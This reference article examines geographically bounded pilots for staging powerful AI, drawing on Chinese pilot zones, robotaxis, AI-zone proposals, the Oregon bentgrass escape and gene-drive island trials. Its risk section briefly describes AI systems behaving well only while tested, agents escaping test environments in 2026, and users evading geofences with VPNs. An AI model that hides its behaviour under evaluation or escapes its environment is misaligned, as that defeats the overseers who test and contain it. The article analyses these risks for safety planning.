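# Geographically Bounded Pilots as a Way of Staging Powerful AI

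## What a geographically bounded pilot is and who has proposed one for AI

A geographically bounded pilot is a real deployment of an AI system that law or technology limits to one place, such as a city, a region or a special zone. Its sponsors use it to decide whether to release the system more widely. It is a form of staging, which means releasing a system in steps, each conditional on what the previous step showed. AI companies already stage releases in other ways. They may give a new model to selected testers before paying customers, or hold back its riskier functions for some months. A bounded pilot stages by territory, so the system affects everyone in the chosen place and, at least in principle, nobody outside it.

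Geographically bounded pilots matter most for powerful AI, meaning general-purpose systems that can do skilled work or act on their own, and that could cause large-scale harm if they fail or are misused.

In an invented example, a country of 50 million people is considering an AI agent service to handle benefit claims and routine medical requests. An agent carries out tasks by itself, while a chatbot only answers questions. The government first switches the service on in a single region of 1 million people. The pilot share, written s, is the fraction of the service's eventual users who live in that region, which here is 2 percent.

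In a regional pilot, the benefits office, the clinics, the employers and the people who try to cheat the system all adapt to the service together, roughly as they would after a national launch. A pilot with a million volunteers scattered over the country could expose the same number of people, but a clinic would see one patient in fifty using the service and carry on as before. The disadvantage of using a region is that it has peculiarities of its own, which a scattered sample averages out.

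A local launch counts as a pilot only if the decision to expand is still open. A firm that opens in one country first because it is waiting for licences elsewhere has already decided to expand, so its launch is not a pilot.

### Containing harm, learning, and winning support

People run pilots for three quite different purposes, and much of the confusion about them comes from treating the three as one.

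The idea appeals for AI because a regional boundary can contain harm. Suppose a fault in the service wrongly cuts off benefits for one resident in a thousand. That would affect 1,000 people in the region, compared with 50,000 in the whole country. Only some harms can be contained this way. The containable share, c, is the fraction of a system's possible harm that grows with the number of people exposed and stays where they are. Harm from missed payments is mostly containable, but a thief who copies the model's parameters out of the regional data centre can run the model anywhere.

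People can also learn from a pilot. How much they learn about danger depends on the detection probability, d, which is the chance that a pilot of a harmful system reveals the harm and leads to a halt before expansion. A fault that the pilot reveals but officials ignore does not count as detected.

A government that already favours a policy may also run a pilot to win support from doctors, unions or the treasury, and to get the necessary systems working before the national launch. This isn't dishonest as long as everybody knows the purpose. But containment, learning and winning support call for different pilots. Containment calls for a small region, and a sponsor who wants support will pick the best-run city available. Learning calls for a large region that is typical of the country, because in a region with a million users, a fault that strikes one user in a million would affect about one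 person, and probably no one would recognise it.

English social policy shows how easily the last purpose takes over. *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015) reconstructs three pilot programmes in health and social care from 31 interviews and more than 50 policy documents. In one programme, run in thirteen councils, researchers randomly assigned people who needed social care either to a budget for buying their own services or to the usual services. Less than a year in, before the researchers had reported their results, a new minister, Ivan Lewis, announced that individual budgets would become national policy. Staff then had to prepare for the rollout while explaining to people in the control group why they could not have a budget yet.

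Another of the programmes tested remote monitoring of patients at three sites, in a randomised trial of over 6,000 people. Such a trial is meant for cases where there is real doubt about whether the technology works. Yet the Department of Health was at the same time paying for a network to encourage the rest of the health service to invest in the same technology, and interviewees told the researchers that a key motive for such an ambitious trial was to convince critics. In a companion article, *Policy experiments* (2015), the same three researchers concluded that officials expected the trials to confirm a direction they had already chosen.

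Three cases from one department are a small sample, but Ettelt and colleagues chose more rigorous programmes, all with independent evaluators, so less careful ones probably held to their purpose no better. They grouped the motives they found into four types: experiment, early implementation, demonstration by the most capable localities, and learning how to operate a policy. Containing harm was not a motive, which makes sense for home-care budgets, where the worst outcome of a wider launch was wasted money and some badly arranged care. The English experience therefore provides no evidence about the purpose that matters most for powerful AI.

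It is directly relevant to the other two purposes. Because d includes the halt, a minister who announces the national launch halfway through a pilot pushes d towards zero, however good the monitoring is.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest of the modern precedents is the special economic zone (SEZ), a delimited area with its own rules on trade, tax or regulation. China opened its first SEZs in 1980–81 to attract foreign technology and investment, and Shenzhen, on the border with Hong Kong, became the best known. Containment was part of the design. For years a guarded fence separated the Shenzhen zone from the rest of the province, and mainland Chinese needed a permit to enter. Zones then multiplied, and *Location Is Everything*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Chinese government's 2018 audit counted 2,543 development zones of various kinds. At that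 scale, China was no longer testing whether zones work. Their effect on the economy is hard to assess and involves effects both inside and outside the boundary.

China also made a general method of trying a policy in one place before adopting it everywhere, which the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann called "experimentation under hierarchy". As *Institutionalized trial and error* summarises his model, most experiments begin with local officials who face a pressing problem or hope to advance their careers. If the results please their superiors, central leaders approve the experiment as a model and let other localities try it too. Each of these localities is an experimentation point, and Chinese officials describe the spread as going "from point to surface". National law comes last and codifies a practice that already exists. The hierarchy is the centre's power to choose which experiments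 spread and which stop.

Heilmann found that the method worked for economic reform, where officials and their allies could gain from new kinds of business, but largely failed to provide social goods, which would have needed pressure from society and strict enforcement by the central government. The invented service handles benefit claims and medical requests, so it belongs with the social goods.

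The method has also changed since Heilmann described it. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* uses two cities' experiments in attracting foreign investment to argue that pressure from the top under Xi Jinping has turned experimenting from a choice into an obligation. Officials who have to run experiments probably also feel some pressure to report success. The government has often run trials in several waves before deciding on a national rollout, as *Policy Experimentation in China* notes, but the trial sites were not typical of the country, which is a problem for anyone choosing a pilot site.

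The American version is based on federalism and a 1932 dissent by Justice Louis Brandeis. The US Supreme Court had struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to enter the ice business. Brandeis wrote that a state may serve as a laboratory and try social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". He asserted more than argued that the risks would stay within the state, though for an ice licence this was close to true.

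Robotaxis are the closest thing to a bounded pilot of AI that companies have run at scale. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, opened its driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco and Los Angeles. Each car stays in its service area because of a geofence, a technical limit that stops a system from operating outside set coordinates or for users outside a territory. The boundary holds well because a car can only be in one place at a time, unlike software that answers claims over the internet.

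The last precedent for geographically bounded pilots is the regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tests a product under supervision and modified rules for a limited time. Britain's financial regulator popularized sandboxes from 2016. Most also limit the number of customers, but few limit the territory, so they are a better model for the legal side of a pilot than for its geography.

### Proposals to confine development to one site

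Writers on AI risk who propose geographic limits have mostly wanted to confine the building of the most advanced systems, not their use. Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, gave the idea its best-known form in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. Hogarth used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops without supervision and can transform the world around it. The essay offers "The Island" as a thought experiment. Experts trying to build such a system would work in a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks, and all other attempts would be illegal. Products could leave the island for commercial use only after their makers had proved them safe.

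Hogarth argued that a few companies were racing towards a system they did not know how to control, and that many of the people involved admitted in private that they had no way to slow down together. Moving the work to an intergovernmental body would remove the profit motive, and Hogarth pointed to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as proof that governments can run dangerous or expensive science jointly for decades. Hogarth modelled the strictness of the rules on those for gain-of-function research, in which biologists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. Narrow AI tools would be regulated more like new medicines.

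Hogarth was the first to raise the obvious objection, which is that rival laboratories and rival states would have to agree to the scheme. He predicts in the essay that the race will probably continue until a catastrophe wakes people up. The proposal also requires a system to be proven safe before it leaves the island, but Hogarth describes today's large models as belonging to a "largely pre-scientific" period in which nobody can demonstrate likely outcomes in advance. If that description is right, systems might never leave the island, which some readers will consider a merit.

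Six months later, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an institution based on this idea. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work. MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to train AI above a set amount of computing power, and its member states would ban everyone else from doing so. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ operations for a single training run, about the size that Hogarth's essay gives for the largest run of 2022. Cloud-computing providers, who already track how much their customers use, would block larger runs, and member states would control exports of specialised AI chips. Inside MAGIC's facility, researchers would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and make those provably safe before slowly expanding, and they would stop and wait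 if the proof failed.

Under most AI regulation, a system is tested after its developer has built it. Hausenloy and colleagues went this far because they held that such testing comes too late for systems whose abilities may jump during training. They pointed out that governments control biological weapons before anyone makes one. Computing power is the natural target for controls because large training runs need many chips, which inspectors can find. The researchers cited an estimate that fewer than 100 actors, perhaps 30, could assemble enough chips.

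The paper lists many of the difficulties. Better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power, so the limit would have to keep falling. A single centre would lose the variety of approaches that speeds up research. Wide membership would strengthen the ban but make secrets harder to keep. The most serious objection is that the United States, China and other countries might never agree to the ban, a question the paper explicitly sets aside. This objection has grown stronger since 2023, when a limit of 10²⁴ would have covered only a handful of models. Developers have now trained many above it, so a treaty would have to deal with existing systems that people rely on.

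Neither the Island nor MAGIC is a bounded pilot, because nobody outside the staff would use the system until the decision to release it. Both would contain the system more tightly than a pilot could, but would give up most of what developers could learn from one. A footnote in the MAGIC paper quotes the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do. Hausenloy and colleagues take the remark as evidence that current models are too opaque to release. It equally supports running a pilot in a region of a million people, provided the things discovered there are survivable.

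More recent work on single projects tends to focus on national ones. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers an extreme scenario in which the US government has taken control of frontier AI, partly because companies may need its help to stop a determined state from stealing their models. This paper too is concerned with where the system is built and who guards it, and does not discuss which population should encounter it first.

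### What governments and companies call AI zones

Officials and companies have produced many "AI zones." Most have nothing to do with containing risk, though the name suggests something closer to a bounded pilot.

China's programme comes nearest. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (August 2019) defined the zones as areas for technology demonstrations, policy tests and social experiments, and set a target of about 20 by 2023. Beijing had become the first zone that February. CSET's *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020) recorded 11 by March 2020, including Shanghai, Shenzhen and one county, Deqing, which specialised in autonomous driving and smart farming. CSIS counts 18 cities so far.

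The ministry wanted the social experiments to be long-term, interdisciplinary studies of how AI affects the behaviour of people and organisations, the structure of employment, and incomes. Each city reports every year, and the ministry turns what works into examples for the whole country. This is Heilmann's "point to surface", with the central government setting the theme in advance. A related Chinese programme, for "intelligent social governance", has since gained its own rules for such experiments. SESEC's *China Guidelines for Building Smart Society and Governance Framework* describes three phases: organised implementation, scientific measurement and comprehensive feedback.

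Learning is therefore a stated aim of the zones, but containment is not. The 2019 guidelines have no rule for halting an application that does harm, and they don't require a system on trial in a zone to stay inside it. CSET summarised the main purpose as expanding the AI industry where it was already established, and the entry conditions fit that summary. In principle a city needed a core AI industry worth more than 5 billion yuan (about $700 million at the time), adjacent industries worth more than 20 billion yuan, strong universities and a budget for promoting AI. If the invented country chose its region this way, it would learn how the service performs in the place best prepared for it.

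Oman's zone is newer and simpler. The Sultanate of Oman's *Royal Decree 50/2026 Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Special Zone* (2026), dated 30 April 2026, has four short articles. They create the zone in the Governorate of Muscat, provide for an operator, give the zone's projects the incentives in the existing law on economic zones, and bring the decree into force. None of them covers testing or risk. Decree's legal commentary, *The Artificial Intelligence Special Zone in Muscat* (2026), describes the incentives, which include up to thirty years without corporate income tax and work permits within five working days. Omani law otherwise applies in full, including a rule against hiring foreign software engineers, which seems ill-suited to an AI zone.

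*Oman's artificial intelligence (AI) zone in a nutshell*, a 2026 column in the Oman Observer, wrote that the country wanted a "controlled environment" for AI, meaning a place where start-ups can build, test and expand faster than usual. The site covers about 104,000 square metres, or some fifteen football pitches. Companies may well try out applications there, but no resident population will live with those applications.

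In the United States, proposals for AI zones have mostly been about construction. In November 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed "AI Economic Zones", in which state and federal governments would speed up permits for data centres and for the solar arrays, wind farms and reopened nuclear reactors to power them. States that gave subsidies could ask for a share of the computing power for their public universities. OpenAI repeated the idea in January 2025, when SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that each region would specialise according to its economy, such as farming in Kansas. Daniel Goetzel, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, said that towns would get construction jobs, tax revenue and a famous partner, but would bear the strain on the electricity grid and the risks of a hurried review. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), published in September 2025, still called for faster permits and more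 power but no longer mentioned the zones.

In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes a similar proposal. The federal government would pick areas where firms could quickly build clusters of computers drawing at least 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. In return, the firms would have to protect their systems against theft and sabotage by foreign states. A regional pilot would also need this form of containment, because a stolen model could be used outside the region. But this security would not limit where the systems' users are, and neither American proposal would test an AI system on anyone before wider release.

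### Staging advanced AI by place

A search found no proposals from 2025 or 2026 that explicitly stage advanced AI by place. It may have missed some, but the idea clearly has no prominent advocate.

The recent plans that involve staging either stage AI development by time or stage a rule by place. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, propose slowing research so that superintelligence does not arrive before 2040. In May, China Daily's *Pilot AI boundaries leave room for innovation* (2026) discussed a Chinese programme that starts ethics review of AI in the provinces and cities that host national zones for AI industry and applications, with a view to extending it to the whole country. The programme tests the review procedure, and the AI systems under review can be on sale everywhere in the meantime.

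We can only guess why nobody has joined the two halves. Software crosses borders easily, so territory may look like the wrong unit for a pilot. Companies earn more from a wide release than a narrow one. The people who worry most about advanced AI tend to worry about stolen models, engineered diseases and systems that escape control, and limiting a pilot to a region of 1 million people does little to protect the other 49 million from those.

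## Deciding which risks a place can hold

A regional boundary contains only some harms, so before choosing a region, the sponsor of a pilot has to list what the system could do wrong and ask whether each harm would stay inside the region.

### Four tests for a risk

Four questions settle most cases:

- Is the harm local? A wrongly refused benefit claim hurts the claimant, the family and perhaps the landlord, nearly all of whom live in the region. A fraudulent email written with the system's help can go to anyone.
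- Is it reversible? The benefits office can repay missed money, but nobody can take back a file that strangers have copied. Deaths fall somewhere between. Nobody can undo them, but they stop accumulating once the operator switches the system off.
- Is it visible within the pilot's life? A wrong dose may show within hours. A missed cancer may show three years later, when the pilot is over and the service is national.
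- Does it depend on how many people are exposed? Fifty times as many patients means roughly fifty times as many wrong doses. Help with a biological weapon needs only one user with the wrong intentions, and a region of a million people may well have one.

Locality and dependence on numbers together determine the containable share, c. Visibility strongly affects the detection probability, d. Reversibility determines how much a halt helps once someone orders it.

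The table applies the questions to eight risks. The entries are judgements about a general-purpose system that a company runs over the internet and tries out in one region for a year or two. "Weights" are a model's parameters.

| Risk | Local? | Reversible? | Visible during the pilot? | Grows with number exposed? | Can a region hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic injury | Yes | Not for victims, but crashes stop when the cars do | Yes, except for rare kinds of crash | Yes | Yes |
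| Medical error | Yes | Often, if caught early | Wrong doses yes, missed diagnoses often later | Yes | Mostly |
| Job loss | Mostly | Slowly | Only the beginning of it | Yes | Partly |
| Mass persuasion | No | Hardly | Rarely | Yes | Poorly |
| Cyberattack | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Weakly; a few skilled users are enough | No |
| Help with biological weapons | No | No | Probably not | Hardly; one user is enough | No |
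| Theft of weights | No | No | Not necessarily | No | No |
| Loss of control | No | Perhaps not | Not if the system behaves well on trial | Hardly | No |

Job loss is a mixed case. If the agent service takes over claims processing, most of the clerks who lose their jobs live in the region. But employers reorganise over years, so a short pilot shows only the first dismissals. A firm may also use the service to win work from competitors elsewhere, and then some jobs are lost outside the region.

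Mass persuasion has less effect on a smaller audience, but restricting a pilot to one region would not contain it, because residents post online, phone their relatives and vote in national elections. Evaluators would probably also miss much of the effect inside the region, because people are poor at reporting why they changed their minds.

The risk of theft hardly depends on the number of users, because a thief needs only one badly guarded computer that holds the weights. The developer could reduce the risk by keeping the weights in its own best-guarded building and letting the region connect to them, but it could do the same for a national launch.

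Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot correct. A system that can tell it is being tested might behave well until the test ends, and a regional border would not stop a system that broke into other computers. In 2026, AI agents escaped test environments, which drew scrutiny from European regulators.

The same public service can have quite different values of c, depending on its software. If the invented country builds its benefits agent on a narrow program that can only read claims and approve payments, nearly all the possible harm is wrong decisions about residents, and c is close to 1. If it uses a leading general-purpose model that a resident can coax into writing attack code, c is lower, and users elsewhere who get round the geographic block lower it further.

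### How much harm a pilot avoids

A simple model shows how these quantities combine. It is this reference's own arithmetic and comes from no published study.

Suppose that a harmful system, released to the whole country at once, would do harm H before somebody stopped it. A pilot covers a share s of the population, so it does only that share of the containable harm, or csH. For everything else the model assumes the worst, which is that harm no boundary can contain occurs in full once the system runs anywhere. The pilot by itself therefore does

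H[cs + (1 − c)].

The invented region has 2 percent of the population (s = 0.02). If all the harm is containable, a pilot there causes 2 percent of H, the harm from a national launch. If only 90 percent is containable (c = 0.9), the pilot causes 11.8 percent of H, and if half is containable (c = 0.5), it causes 51 percent.

What happens next depends on d. With probability d, the pilot reveals the harm and officials halt the system, so the country suffers only the pilot's harm. With probability 1 − d, they go ahead and the country suffers H in total. The expected harm is

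d·H[cs + (1 − c)] + (1 − d)·H = H[1 − d·c·(1 − s)].

Staging therefore avoids a share d·c·(1 − s) of H. If monitoring is good and the harm is mostly containable, say d = 0.8 and c = 0.9, that share is about 71 percent. If d = 0.3 and c = 0.5, it is about 15 percent.

Even with perfect monitoring, a pilot cannot avoid more than the share c. The size of the region has little effect on containment. Halving it to 500,000 people raises (1 − s) only from 0.98 to 0.99, while enlarging it to 5 million lowers (1 − s) to 0.90. The larger pilot still avoids more harm if the extra people raise d by about a tenth, for example from 0.30 to 0.33. Because d depends heavily on how many people the pilot covers and for how long, sponsors who shrink a pilot to reduce risk may well make the country less safe.

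The most important thing the formula leaves out is the benefit lost by delay. Let B be the benefit that a good system would bring the whole country during the months the pilot takes, and let p be the chance that the system is harmful. People outside the region then lose (1 − p)(1 − s)B on average by waiting, and staging saves p·d·c·(1 − s)·H. The factor (1 − s) cancels, so staging is worthwhile when

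p·d·c·H > (1 − p)·B.

If there is a one in ten chance that the system is harmful, H must be at least 12.5 times B to justify a delay in the favourable case above (d = 0.8, c = 0.9), and at least 60 times B in the unfavourable one. A delay is easy to justify for a service that saves people some time on forms, because B is small, but much harder to justify for a treatment that would save many lives every month.

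The formula also treats H as fixed, although a national launch would probably reveal a fault sooner than a pilot because more people would encounter it. Some harms appear only when nearly everyone uses a system, for instance if every benefits office fails on the same morning and no neighbouring office can take over the work. A pilot would not cause such a failure or give warning of it. Using a single c and a single d also hides the differences between risks. Harms that spread beyond a region are often also hard to detect, so a sponsor should apply the formula to each serious risk separately before adding up the results.

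### Field trials of organisms that spread

Biologists' open-air trials of organisms that reproduce come closer than any policy experiment to a risk that a boundary cannot contain. One of the best-documented failures involves a grass for golf courses. In the 1990s two American companies, Scotts and Monsanto, began engineering creeping bentgrass to survive glyphosate, the weedkiller sold as Roundup. In 2002, before regulators had approved the grass for general sale, farmers planted 162 hectares of it for seed inside a 4,500-hectare control area near Madras, Oregon.

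The site looked suitable. The state's agriculture department chose irrigated land surrounded by dry sagebrush, according to *Escaped GMO bentgrass creates bitter divide in Eastern Oregon still* (Rosen, 2018). The department wanted to keep the new grass far from the Willamette Valley, across the mountains, where farmers run a grass-seed industry worth $1 billion a year. Scotts had already completed dozens of field trials, and rules inside the control area set minimum distances between the engineered crop and its relatives.

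The gene escaped in the first season that the grass flowered. In *Evidence for landscape-level, pollen-mediated gene flow from genetically modified creeping bentgrass*, Watrud, Lee and colleagues (2004) tested seedlings from sentinel bentgrass plants and from related plants already growing in the area. They found evidence that the gene had reached 75 of the 138 sentinels and 29 of the 69 resident plants. Some of the pollen had travelled 13 miles. Then, in August 2003, two windstorms scattered seed beyond the control area.

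Scotts took the fields out of production that summer and began removing escaped plants. *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass* (Zapiola and Mallory-Smith, 2017) describes a survey of 610 km of canal banks, roadsides and pipelines from 2003 to 2006. In 2006, three years after the crop had gone, 62 percent of the creeping bentgrass plants tested carried the gene. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith returned at least once a year from 2008 to 2016 and found resistant plants every time. Farmers and irrigation staff had probably helped the grass by spraying glyphosate, which killed its competitors. The grass had also crossed with two other species, and clean-up crews could easily overlook the hybrids because they don't look like bentgrass.

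In 2010 landowners in Malheur County, on Oregon's eastern border, found resistant bentgrass clogging their irrigation ditches. It had crossed the Snake River from smaller seed fields in Idaho. The US Department of Agriculture had already fined Scotts $500,000, the most it could. In 2017 the department gave up regulating the grass. According to Rosen, the company's duty to pay for the clean-up, a reported $250,000 a year, ended in 2018. Nobody Rosen interviewed expected to eradicate the grass.

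In the model's terms, d was close to 1 but c was low. Scientists saw the escape almost at once and the planting stopped after a single seed harvest, yet the gene was still there thirteen years later. The reasons for the low c were known in advance. Bentgrass is a perennial, the wind carries its pollen, and it breeds with wild relatives that grew nearby. Mallory-Smith told Rosen she had warned the department that allowing the seed fields amounted to approving the grass for general release.

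The limit on area still helped. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith expected far more resistant pollen if farmers had planted the grass widely, and Scotts eventually promised not to sell it. The escaped grass has therefore been a costly nuisance in three counties rather than nationwide, so the model's assumption that uncontainable harm occurs in full is too pessimistic for this case. The grass was also fairly mild for an escaped organism, since glyphosate resistance is an advantage only where somebody sprays glyphosate.

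Gene drives are a harder case because they are designed to spread. A parent normally passes a given gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome in the cells that make eggs and sperm, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. A small release of a "low-threshold" drive can carry a trait through a whole population. Researchers hope to use such drives against malaria, by reducing the number of mosquitoes or by making them unable to transmit the parasite.

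In 2014, the World Health Organization set out a phased pathway for engineered mosquitoes, from laboratory tests to small confined releases, then larger open trials that measure disease, and finally general use with continued monitoring. James, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool*, considered how this pathway would have to change for a low-threshold drive. They put the main safety decision at the end of the laboratory work, before any release, because removing the gene from wild mosquitoes afterwards would be difficult. Releases of insects to control pests follow the same principle. James and colleagues also wanted outside experts to publish an assessment of all the hazards, and they recommended an isolated site for the first small release.

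Once a gene drive is in the wild, the remaining phases of testing have no clear boundaries between them. *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive* (Connolly, Burt and colleagues, 2024) describes field testing as "a spectrum of expanding releases". Officials cannot use a trial's results to decide whether to expand it if the mosquitoes are already spreading.

An island might restore that choice. In *Selection of sites for field trials of genetically engineered mosquitoes*, Lanzaro, Campos and colleagues (2021) compared 22 African islands by size, terrain, distance from the mainland, and ship and air traffic. They analysed the genomes of 420 mosquitoes to see how isolated the island populations were. *Practical Application of a Relationship-Based Model to Engagement* reports that their programme chose São Tomé and Príncipe, two islands more than 200 km out in the Gulf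 of Guinea. Lanzaro and colleagues rejected two safer designs, large outdoor cages because they leave out the food web and the way mosquitoes disperse, and a weaker gene drive because it cannot spread far enough to be useful across a continent.

Researchers disagree sharply about the plan. In *Is Gene Drive Research Losing Traction?* (2025), Gregory Lanzaro and Ana Kormos complained that the field was stalling and urged support for a first confined trial. The biologist Kevin Esvelt shared their frustration, but argued in *Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation* (2025) that releasing a self-propagating drive "isn't a trial – it's deployment". A single pregnant mosquito in a vehicle could end the isolation, as could someone determined to carry mosquitoes out. Esvelt noted that people had smuggled a rabbit virus into New Zealand despite its strict border controls. He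 also warned that an unplanned spread across Africa would destroy public trust even if it did no ecological damage. He would instead test drives that make the same genetic change but fade out over some generations, so that only the communities near the release need to agree to it.

Lanzaro and Kormos (2025) replied in *Response to “Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation”* that the genomes show that the island mosquitoes are isolated even from those on neighbouring islands. They added that even a low-threshold drive has a threshold, so a few stray mosquitoes are very unlikely to transform a species, and that a saboteur could steal a localised drive just as easily. Their main point was that a trial of a localised drive would not test the product Africa needs.

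Their point about the saboteur is weak, because a localised drive that somebody carried to the mainland should usually die out there. The point about the threshold fits badly with the 2021 article, which called the drives "threshold-independent" and said they would spread from very low frequencies. The genetic evidence is better, but it mainly measures past mosquito movement, and a trial that people feel strongly about may give somebody a new reason to move mosquitoes. *Assessing the population genetic structure and demographic history* (2026), a study of mosquitoes in Uganda, found lake islands promising for trials but warned that mosquitoes could reinvade them from the mainland. Mosquitoes can usually leave an island by the same routes they use to reach it.

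Lanzaro and Kormos have a stronger case on the value of testing the real product. James and colleagues had also cautioned that a self-limiting version would not interact with its surroundings in exactly the same way, and that testing it first could cause an appreciable delay. Malaria killed an estimated 445,000 people in 2016, so B in the inequality above is enormous. Both sides think trials should have begun years ago, but none had begun by December 2025.

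Neither side would let the field trial be the first serious test of safety. For an AI system, the counterpart of the laboratory phase is testing before release for hacking ability, knowledge useful in making weapons, and attempts to escape control. A regional pilot can follow that testing but cannot replace it.

### Limits by user, task and time

When no site can contain a risk, a developer can restrict something other than location, such as who can use the model. Anthropic did this twice in 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws, but did not release it to the public. Under *Project Glasswing*, eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, used the model for defensive security work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic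 committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The company said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing limited access to Claude Mythos mainly by user, restricting it to security researchers. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls it a "differential access program". The project also limited access by time. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison explained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the industry needed time to prepare and that such abilities would soon spread.

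A limit by place would have been nearly useless, because the risk of cyberattack depends far more on who the user is than on where they are. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in Oregon and nobody else, criminals in Oregon could have attacked computers anywhere, and software maintainers in other states could not have used it for defence.

It is harder to say how much the restriction achieved. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gives the sceptics' best evidence, which is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and its launch led to no catastrophe. Keeping one company's model back gives defenders much less of a head start if a comparable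 model is on general sale. The list of users also later grew to several hundred organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*, and access might leak from any of them.

On 9 June Anthropic switched to limiting use by task. It released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The system card, a technical report published with the model, describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one underlying model (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 works with classifiers, programs that check requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers) (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s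 Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*). When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

Anthropic said that the safeguards came into play in less than 5 percent of cases. That figure shows how often the safeguards affected users, but it doesn't measure safety because it leaves out the dangerous requests that the classifiers missed. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that a company representative conceded that the classifiers might block some harmless requests at first. A limit by task applies equally to a security engineer and a burglar who type the same question.

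Anthropic runs both models on its own service, so it can also withdraw them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* includes notices that the company suspended access to both and later restored it. A developer that releases a model as open weights, which anyone can download, gives up this option. After that, no one can reliably limit the model's use by place, user, task or time.

Limits by place, user and task suit different risks. A limit by place is best when harm falls on the people around the system and evaluators need to watch a whole community adapt, as with robotaxis, benefit claims or routine medical advice. A limit by user is better when the danger comes from a few people's intentions and only a modest number of trustworthy users need the ability, but smaller firms then have to wait, even though they may be just as exposed to attack. A limit by task works when software can recognise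 the dangerous requests and most users can do without the answers, which is probably truer of virus engineering than of computer security.

Limits by time help only if somebody uses the delay to reduce the risk. Software companies can repair flaws during a three-month delay, but the same delay does not protect against a biological weapon unless governments use it to work on vaccines, detection or controls on laboratory supplies. None of the four kinds of limit is a good answer to loss of control, since they all depend on the system staying within the limits its operators set.

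Combining a regional pilot with other limits is usually sensible. Suppose a national launch of the benefits agent would do 100 units of harm, half of it containable. With d = 0.8, the regional pilot avoids about 39 units in expectation and leaves 61. Task limits alone would leave 55 units if they blocked nine-tenths of the uncontainable harm. Using both would leave about 16. Nine-tenths is optimistic, and the calculation also assumes that the task limits stay in place when the service goes national. If the national version drops them, the pilot will have tested a different system from the one released.

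## Keeping an AI system inside the boundary

So far, we have assumed in our calculations that everyone in the region, and nobody outside it, can use the benefits service. That boundary is easy to enforce for a car, but for software somebody has to build it, and it can fail in five ways: outsiders can gain access, the computation can run elsewhere, a thief can copy the weights, the system's outputs can leave the region, and an agent can act on computers or people far away. Most methods prevent one or two of these.

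### Ways of tying a system to a place

Before a robotaxi company starts service in a city, it maps the streets in detail and programs the approved area into the car's planning software. The booking app rejects destinations outside the area, and the planning software excludes routes that cross its edge. The car determines its position from satellite signals and by matching sensor readings to the map. The boundary restricts where the company offers rides, but the company may still collect recordings from the car and update its software from another state.

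An online service has to infer where each request comes from. The easiest way is to look up the sender's internet address in a database that matches addresses to places. These databases usually get the country right but are much less reliable for a city or region, partly because mobile networks send many customers' traffic through a few central sites. A user can also defeat the check with a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through a server somewhere else, so the service receives the server's address instead of the user's.

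Phone numbers and payment cards are harder to fake, though people can buy both. They work better for countries than for regions, since a mobile number's national prefix gives little indication of which region its owner lives in. An identity check requires a government document and usually a matching selfie. It establishes who opened an account, but someone else may use the account later.

The invented country has an advantage over a private company here because its benefits office already has a register of who lives where. It can enrol the region's residents by name and ignore internet addresses.

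A licence limits, by law or contract, whom the operator may serve. It works through penalties, so it mainly restrains firms with something to lose. It can also cover things that technical checks can't detect, such as who owns a customer. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*, Anthropic's rules exclude people and businesses in unsupported regions, including China, as well as companies elsewhere that are controlled from those regions.

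The strictest arrangement is to install servers inside the region with no outside connection, for example in the basement of the main hospital. Users must be on the local network, and anything the system produces leaves the region only if a person physically carries it. But the developer has to put a copy of the weights in a building that is probably less secure than its own, and engineers at headquarters can't watch the system live or switch it off.

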